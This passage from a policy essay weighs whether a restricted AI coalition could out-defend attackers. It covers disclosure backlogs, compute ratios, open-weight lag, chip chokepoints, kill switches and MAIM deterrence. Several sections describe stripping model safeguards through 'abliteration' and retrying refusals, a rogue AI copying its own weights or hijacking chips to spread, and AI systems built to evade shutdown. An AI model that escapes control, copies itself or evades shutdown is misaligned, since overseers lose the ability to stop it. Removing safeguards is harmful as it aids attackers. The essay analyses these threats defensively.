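| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
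| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers asked for them. Anthropic calls human checking the "rate limiting step", but patching is also slow, because maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

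In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to how recently it had sent the reports. That explanation has become less convincing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Between then and 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some reports are mistaken or describe flaws that need no repair, so the real backlog is smaller.

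How much smaller is in dispute. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed list of findings, compared with 629 in the headline count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. He adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own software, so the open-source figures may understate what the project has achieved.

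Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Overworked maintainers may therefore spend time on less urgent repairs.

With more compute, defenders could find more possible flaws, but some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* cites a survey in which 11 of 23 critical open-source projects had only one or two maintainers. A coalition could pay for more maintainers, and AI could draft and test patches. But Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, told Higgins that getting a project to accept a fix is the tricky step, because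 open source has always depended on trust. Maintainers have good reason to be careful with code from strangers, and building trust takes time even when money is available.

The zero-day model assumes that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a fraction *f*, the attacker is left with

$$S = A\left(1 - \frac{fD}{N}\right)$$

Suppose defenders find all 100 flaws in a program but have repaired only one in eight when an attacker finds 50. The attacker can still use about 44 of them. If defenders had instead found only 60 flaws but repaired them all, the attacker could use about 20. A head start in finding flaws is therefore worth little unless defenders use it to repair the flaws before attackers get similar models.

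### Why a vaccine takes longer than its design

Developers can send a finished software patch to every user within hours, but a medical countermeasure has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Getting vaccines to most of the world took much longer.

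Ten times the compute would have saved at most a few days of design in the vaccine's eleven-month development. Researchers had to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and then for enough infections to show whether the vaccine worked. AI might help them choose better vaccine candidates or plan smaller trials, but it can't make a person develop immunity sooner.

Money shortened some of the later steps. Under Operation Warp Speed, the American government paid companies to make doses before the trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. A rich coalition could do the same and keep spare factories ready.

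Attackers also face delays, because making a pathogen requires materials, laboratory skill and repeated attempts, and biological work takes time however much compute is available. But attackers can do that work in secret, and defenders may not know what they are facing until people fall ill. If cases doubled every week, 100 infections would become more than 100,000 in ten weeks, long before a vaccine developed as quickly as Moderna's would be ready.

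In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Dario Amodei argues that capable AI could widen this gap. He worries that it may let people use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed as evidence. He presents this as a concern that developers should test for before releasing a model, and gives no measurements of how much current models help.

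Extra resources are more useful before an outbreak, because during the first weeks of an attack a coalition would depend mostly on what it had already built. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their second condition suggests which defences to buy. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose another. The cleaner air that Buterin recommends works against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones. A coalition could install filters and stockpile protective masks years in advance, and use its compute to prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses.

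### The dispute over open models

Amodei made his argument about biology during a dispute over open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting such models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following days, but Anthropic did not. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Its signatories concede that developers can't control a model after releasing its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

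Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop shared security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance wants defenders to run and adapt AI themselves. It argues that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure, and that attackers can misuse closed models too.

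Its main example is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2. Keeping weights secret didn't prevent that break-in, because the attacking models were OpenAI's own. But OpenAI could stop running those models once it knew what they had done, which nobody could have done if the attacker had been running copies of an open-weight model on its own computers.

In his reply to the companies' letter, Amodei disputed that broad access to models necessarily favours defenders. He agreed that open-weight models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban them. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

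The two sides of this debate rely on different examples, and each could be right about its own. An open model that finds software flaws lets defenders share repairs, provided they have the people to make and install them. If the same model also helped someone make a pathogen, defenders who had it too would still have to wait for countermeasures to be tested and manufactured. Releasing the model would increase the capabilities of attackers and defenders at once, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models helps the attacker until the defender can cover nearly every weak point.

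Testing each ability separately would let developers release models that are useful for computer security but weak in dangerous areas of biology. The tests would delay some defenders' access, which would most affect companies that have no closed model to use instead. But the delay is temporary, and a developer can't recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

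## How large the defenders' lead is and how long it lasts

In the earlier examples, the coalition has twenty times the attacker's compute. Against China the ratio is probably closer to seven, and against a criminal group it could be in the thousands. But attackers can also download models that others trained. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so the coalition may have just a few months to prepare for each new capability.

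### Who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

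If the coalition had every chip in the United States, it would have about seven times China's compute. If every other country except China joined as well, it would have nine times. In the earlier example, where restrictions halve the coalition's effectiveness and the attacker has a fourfold advantage, a sevenfold lead would leave the coalition slightly behind even at *k* = 1, and a ninefold lead would put it slightly ahead. At the *k* of 0.65 that AISI's hacking tests imply, neither lead would be enough. China might never attack anyone and might even join the coalition, but no other potential rival has nearly as much compute.

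Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. At the high end, the American lead would fall to about five to one. Chinese customers can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI says American export controls generally allow.

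China's own chip production is much further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

A criminal group's compute is harder to estimate, but it is limited by the group's budget. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. That is roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent for a year. At that price, a group with $15 million a year could rent about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

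An AI running on stolen machines could have almost any amount of compute. If it hijacked 1% of the world's AI chips, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than twice the 81,000 that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) attributes to a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. If it took over all of OpenAI's compute, it would have nearly as much as China, and the defenders would lose those chips.

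| Attacker | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| China, including smuggled chips | about 2 million | 7 to 1 |
| AI in control of all OpenAI's compute | about 1.7 million | 7 to 1 |
| AI that has hijacked 1% of the world's AI chips | about 200,000 | 70 to 1 |
| Criminal group spending $15 million a year | about 1,000 | 14,000 to 1 |

The last three rows are illustrations, and all four compare total compute, most of which is busy with other work.

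### How much is free for defence

The companies with the best models own few of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these middle estimates of how much the five largest American developers were using:

- OpenAI: 1.7 million H100-equivalents
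- Google DeepMind: 1.6 million
- Anthropic: 1.2 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.6 million

A coalition of these five developers alone would have about three times China's total. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and half for research and training. If the other four divided theirs the same way, the five could move about 3 million H100-equivalents to defence without cutting off any customers. But they would have to stop all their research, including research on better defences.

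Hardly any of this compute is idle. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. Some work would be easy to interrupt, though. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose advertisements and posts for its users, and most people could put up with worse recommendations for a week.

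How much compute the coalition commits to defence matters as much as how much it owns. If it committed 5% of American compute and an attacker with China's compute used all of it, the attacker would be using almost three times as much. The coalition would need to commit about 14% to match it. Against the criminal group, 5% would still give the coalition an advantage of about 700 to 1. But if it spread those chips evenly over 100,000 hospitals, power companies and other possible targets, each would have about seven chips against the group's 1,000 until somebody discovered where the attack was.

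### How a capability spreads

The coalition could stay ahead even as its capabilities spread, because falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more people afford a given capability, from a *performance effect*, which lets everyone train a better model for the same money.

Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training and a smaller rival spends $50 million, while the cost of any given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After about 2.7 years, the rival can train a model as good as the leader's first one. By then, the leader can spend $1 billion on a model that would have cost $20 billion at the start.

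The leader therefore discovers a dangerous capability first and has some time to prepare before others reach it. When they do, it can defend against them with a better model. This defense works less well if the capability has a *performance ceiling*, beyond which further training hardly helps. For example, programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for improvement. Finding software flaws could have a ceiling too, because no model can do better than one that finds every flaw in a program. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, smaller rivals gradually catch up.

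Even then, the leader can compensate by running more or faster copies of its models. Pilz and colleagues' main exception is fields that strongly favour attack, where defence may be infeasible even with better models and many more copies. Governments might then have to limit the spread of the capability, for instance by halting research in certain areas. If the capability has already spread, they can still restrict the laboratory equipment and materials needed to make a pathogen.

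Pilz and colleagues also write that the leaders' advantage could shrink if they put safety ahead of new capabilities, a problem that particularly affects a restricted coalition. If a leader decides that a model is uncontrollable and doesn't deploy it, falling costs will eventually let somebody less careful build a similar one.

### Converting compute into time

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a rival with 1/*L* of the leader's budget reaches it after

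$$t = \frac{\log L}{\log g}$$

years. The table applies this to several leads.

| Compute lead | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 10 to 1 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 20 to 1 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 9 months |
| 14,000 to 1 | 8.7 years | 5.3 years | 2.3 years |

The threefold rate fits the older examples that Pilz and colleagues cite. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. The cost of training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. These are individual cases, and Mosaic was describing its own product. The two faster rates in the table are assumptions, included to show how sensitive the result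 is to the rate.

Some recent comparisons suggest even faster progress. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 on its index of general ability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 less than six months later, with about one-eleventh of the estimated training compute. Taken at face value, this means the compute needed to reach a given score fell at a rate of more than a hundredfold a year. But Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and part of the difference may be that Moonshot was more efficient than OpenAI. A follower can also save compute by training on the answers of a stronger model, but only if someone else has already built one.

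The formula assumes the rival's compute stays constant. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a rival started with a tenth of the leader's compute and increased it that fast, while the compute needed for the capability fell threefold a year, it would reach the capability in 1.1 years instead of 2.1.

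### How far behind open-weight models are

The criminal group in the table would need years to train its own version of today's best model, but it can wait for a company to publish one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its October 2025 measurement. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found a longer delay for GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used in its investigation. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

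In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on a simulated company network it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, though a long network attack is closer to what a criminal would attempt. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind at hacking, so the gap may have stopped shrinking.

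These averages may not apply to a sudden advance. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict when open-weight models will match them. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers later found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but was still far behind the leading American models.

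With a delay of six or seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear around October or November 2026. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Healthcare organizations reportedly take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, more than twice as long as a seven-month lead.

Safety work also uses up some of the lead. Leike estimates that aligning a new model takes about three months, which would be most of a four-month lead and almost half of a seven-month one. A developer can avoid part of this loss by giving the model to trusted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

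An attacker doesn't always need a model as good as the coalition's. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive them, and the fixes can reveal the flaws. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and repaired these flaws, so the attacker only had to finish the attack before users received the update.

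Open-weight models could also help an AI running on stolen machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. A hostile AI could therefore run fairly capable helpers on hijacked home computers without breaking into a data centre.

### Models without safeguards

Attackers can easily find models that rarely refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed their safeguards. The count doesn't measure how well these models can hack, but some are versions of leading open-weight models, including GLM-5.3.

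"Abliteration" exploits a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Removing this part made the model much more willing to answer. A free tool called Heretic now removes safeguards from models. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, the model developed working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its restrictions.

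Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into computers. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for "offensive cyber", but others with similar descriptions remained. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, objects that removing a model's refusals doesn't mean anyone will use it to do harm. Defenders need such models too, as Hugging Face's investigation showed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the altered models to everyone makes matters worse.

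Stricter rules at Hugging Face would mainly hinder attackers who lack the skill to modify a model themselves, and even those attackers might not need a modified one. AISI's testers found that safeguards were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame the refusals by trying a few more times.

### Theft

Anyone who stole the weights (trained parameters) of the coalition's best closed model would have that model immediately, without paying to train it. If the thief published the weights, every attacker would have them, and nobody could take them back. If the thief kept the theft secret, the coalition might think it still had months to prepare for an attack.

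A larger coalition gives thieves more places to steal model weights from. As an illustration, if each of five leading developers had an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 23% in one year and 40% in two. The thief could be a spy or an employee, and a model that escaped its developer's control might copy its own weights.

A thief who stole the coalition's model would still need chips to run it, so a criminal group with 1,000 H100-equivalents could run far fewer copies than the coalition. A rival state would gain much more, because it already has the chips to run the model on a large scale. The coalition would regain some of its lead when it trained a better model, unless the thief still had access and stole that one too.

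## What control of chips, infrastructure and law adds

Anyone who steals a model still needs chips and electricity to run it. The coalition's members control many of these supplies, and they also have courts and police. A *chokepoint* is a supply, service or legal power that few actors control and many depend on. The coalition can use one even if its opponent has the smarter AI, because any model stops running when its computer loses power.

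### Who makes the chips

Making advanced AI chips depends on a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or countries friendly to it. For example, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's H200 (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Step | Main suppliers | How soon a cut-off would hurt a rival |
|---|---|---|
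| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type | Over years, because installed machines keep working while spare parts last |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | When stockpiles run out |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mainly TSMC | Within months |
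| Finished chips | Nvidia and other American designers | At once for new data centres, but not for existing ones |

Even a complete cut-off leaves a rival with the chips it already has, so a cut-off mainly lets the coalition's lead grow. In the bookkeeping example, a coalition whose restrictions halve its effectiveness needs about 25 times the attacker's compute to lead at a *k* of 0.65. The American lead over China is about seven to one. If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year and China's didn't grow at all, the lead would reach 25 to one in about sixteen months. In practice, reaching that lead would take longer, because Huawei makes chips and smugglers bring in more. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments would also have to keep cooperating.

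### Selling chips to a rival

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed this policy by saying that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials had apparently come to favour "managed access". They hoped that selling China an older chip while withholding newer ones would slow its efforts to replace American technology.

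Formal rules followed in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), they capped sales to China at half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. The American government also charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

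China's government then held up many of the sales. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

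China did receive some chips. Nvidia sold it $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would have added roughly 30% to China's 2 million H100-equivalents and cut the American lead from 7:1 to about 5.5:1. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

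This record makes it hard to say how much the controls achieved. Smuggled chips may already make up a third of China's compute, and Beijing blocked hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to sell. A government that expects to lose its foreign supply has good reason to accept worse chips now and build its own chip industry.

Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in other countries. On 16 November the American government issued rules to close this gap. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the rules bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, though Nvidia expected other buyers to take the chips. Enforcing the rules will be harder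 than counting chips at a port, because data centres will have to know who their customers really are.

### China's own chokepoint

China controls materials that the coalition needs. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%. China also supplied 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.*

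In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many saw as retaliation for new chip restrictions. It began controlling exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, and in October it announced much broader rules. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) says the new rules covered technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

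Both governments backed down within weeks. China paused the October rules and the ban on the three metals. The United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its export controls to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). In November 2026 China extended its pauses by only two months, to 10 January 2027 for the October rules (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*) and to 27 January for the metals. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that exporters still need licences and still can't sell to American military users (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

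A shortage of gallium or magnets would not disable existing chips, so it would hardly affect an AI conflict that lasted days or weeks. Threatening a shortage is more useful to China before a conflict, because the threat can discourage the coalition from tightening chip controls. New mines and refineries would weaken the threat, but they take years to build.

### Cutting off a running system

Chip controls would do little against a criminal group that needs only 1,000 chips and can rent them, but a group that rents depends on companies that can stop it. A cloud company (one that rents out computers over the internet) can check the group's identity and close its account, a bank can refuse its payments, and a network operator can block its traffic. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so well-run checks at a few companies could cover most of the market. In January 2024 the US Commerce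 Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities.

These measures can take effect within minutes if someone knows which account to close. An attacker using a stolen customer account may pass an identity check, so companies also have to watch for unusual use. Tracking electricity use is a poor way to find small attackers. A thousand H100 chips and their cooling use a little over a megawatt, which hardly stands out on a national grid, while a million use more than a gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces.

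Stopping an AI that has spread to many machines is much harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers but have no single switch for a system that runs on many. Companies are testing several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the AI agents responsible and shut down the computers those agents need. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

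Vermeer's 2025 RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines extreme measures that the United States could take quickly and alone against a rogue AI assumed to be spreading worldwide and threatening humanity.

- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions in space can damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions, and nobody knows how well computers inside buildings would survive. Other countries could mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack, and the damage might hurt people more than the AI.
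- **Shutting down the internet.** The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Disabling the most important could slow the AI's spread, but it would also disrupt essential services and would not remove the AI from any machine.
- **Other AI.** One type of program would compete with the hostile AI for computing power. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the hostile AI and delete it.

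Vermeer thinks the third approach is more likely to work than the others, though still highly speculative. Like the rest of the coalition's AI, his hunter AI might be too weak to win because of the limits that keep it under human control. But it could have whole data centres to itself, while its opponent would have to compete for every computer it used. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might outweigh the limits if capability depends on compute.

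The bookkeeping inequality gives a rough estimate of the compute needed. Suppose the hostile AI has hijacked 1% of the world's AI chips, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents. To reach the 25-to-one advantage from the earlier example, the coalition would have to give its hunters about 5 million, roughly a third of all American AI compute. It could probably do so in an emergency, but only if the chips' owners had agreed in advance to interrupt their other work.

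Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread around the world. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of any overall strategy. These measures are most useful in the first hours, while the AI still depends on a few machines that defenders can find.

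### What the law allows

The law can give defenders access to computers they would otherwise have to break into. A court can order a cloud company to hand over records or a bank to freeze an account. In 2021 an American court let the FBI remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. The FBI left the owners to repair the flaws the hackers had used.

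What a defensive AI may do depends on who operates it. Barten and Martin distinguish five legal forms. For example, the coalition's AI might trace an attack on a substation to a rented server in another country.

| Legal form | What it may do | Where it must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its client, for example by disconnecting the substation | It has few legal powers outside the client's own systems |
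| Police | Investigate crimes and use wider powers at home | It needs evidence that somebody broke the law, and it can't seize the foreign server itself |
| Army | Disable the server under the law of war | It normally can't act against its own citizens, and the other country may see an act of war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Discovery could escalate the conflict |
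| Sovereign, an AI that advises a head of government or takes over functions of the state | Use any power the constitution gives the government | The constitution limits it, and it may need a democratic mandate of its own |

The quickest lawful way to stop an attack run from a foreign server is often to get the server owner's consent. If a cloud company agrees that its customer is attacking a power grid, it can shut down the server without waiting for military action or a treaty. If the owner wants the attack to continue, perhaps only the police can intervene, and only after somebody has broken a law. They would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power entirely through lawful persuasion.

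Governments could pass laws that give defensive AI broader powers, but those powers could threaten the citizens they were meant to protect. Arranging the handover between organizations beforehand is a less dangerous way to save time. The security company could disconnect the substation while the police asked their foreign counterparts to seize the server, under an agreement that both countries had already tested.

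A coalition that asks foreign courts and companies for help has to provide evidence. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants in an exercise played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to establish was who or what was responsible, because that would shape other countries' responses. A coalition with a reputation for acting lawfully may get help more easily, but it loses time whenever it has to prove its case before acting, which an attacker that breaks the law doesn't have to do.

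### Data centres as targets

The coalition's own compute is concentrated in large buildings that satellites can see. If an attack disabled half of American AI compute, the total would fall from seven times China's to 3.5 times. A criminal group that uses rented or hijacked computers has no comparable site to attack. TSMC's factories in Taiwan are another weak point, since a war there could cut off the coalition's supply of new chips.

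In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this vulnerability could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence, because the rival would threaten them whether it kept control of its AI or lost it. If every state expects this, none will try to get too far ahead. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

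A state could increase the pressure in steps:

1. It spies on the rival's AI developers.
2. It secretly degrades the training of the rival's model.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with hackers.
4. It attacks them physically.
5. It widens the conflict or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states could escape this threat by building data centres underground, which would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also recommend building them far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

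MAIM could help a restricted coalition by stopping a reckless rival from racing ahead while the coalition tested its own AI. But the coalition might itself become the target, because in the earlier example it would need a lead of about 25 to one to make up for its restrictions, and a rival could find a lead that large threatening however carefully the coalition behaved.

### Would the threat work?

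Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a short formula. Let *V* be the value of defeating an enemy, *D* the damage from its retaliation, *I* the cost of attacking and *π* the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. An attacker breaks even when

$$\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

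With *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, a first strike that has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile if victory is worth more than about 12. If the chance is only 10%, victory has to be worth more than 910. According to the paper, the race to AGI has no equivalent threat of retaliation, because a winner that controls its AI would dominate everyone else. MAIM therefore has to stop the leader before it reaches AGI.

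Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) proposes, requires knowing when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and a state may not see how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks has suggested acting when a rival uses thousands of AIs to fully automate AI research, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that waiting that long leaves almost no margin for error. Inspections could give earlier warning, but MIRI considers this circular because a state can't use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections if it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

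A defender of MAIM replied to Wildeford and Delaney that automated research would probably take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for other states to notice and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage because a rival with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might undermine even nuclear deterrence. That incentive is a good reason to expect sabotage attempts, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

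MIRI thinks sabotage would usually cause only a delay. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them. A delay could still help a coalition that only needs time to repair software and install other defences. If it is six months ahead, delaying its rival by six months doubles the time it has.

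The threat also has to be safe enough to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage secretly, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the scheme requires a narrow range of security, strong enough to keep criminals out but weak enough for foreign governments to see developers' progress and sabotage it. A coalition that kept its security that weak would be taking a large risk with its model weights.

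MIRI would set the limits much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of compute in data centres, because other states can monitor these more easily. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient instead of trying to win or slow the race. The coalition could do this by dividing its compute among more sites and countries, which would lose some efficiency but prevent any single attack from destroying most of its lead.

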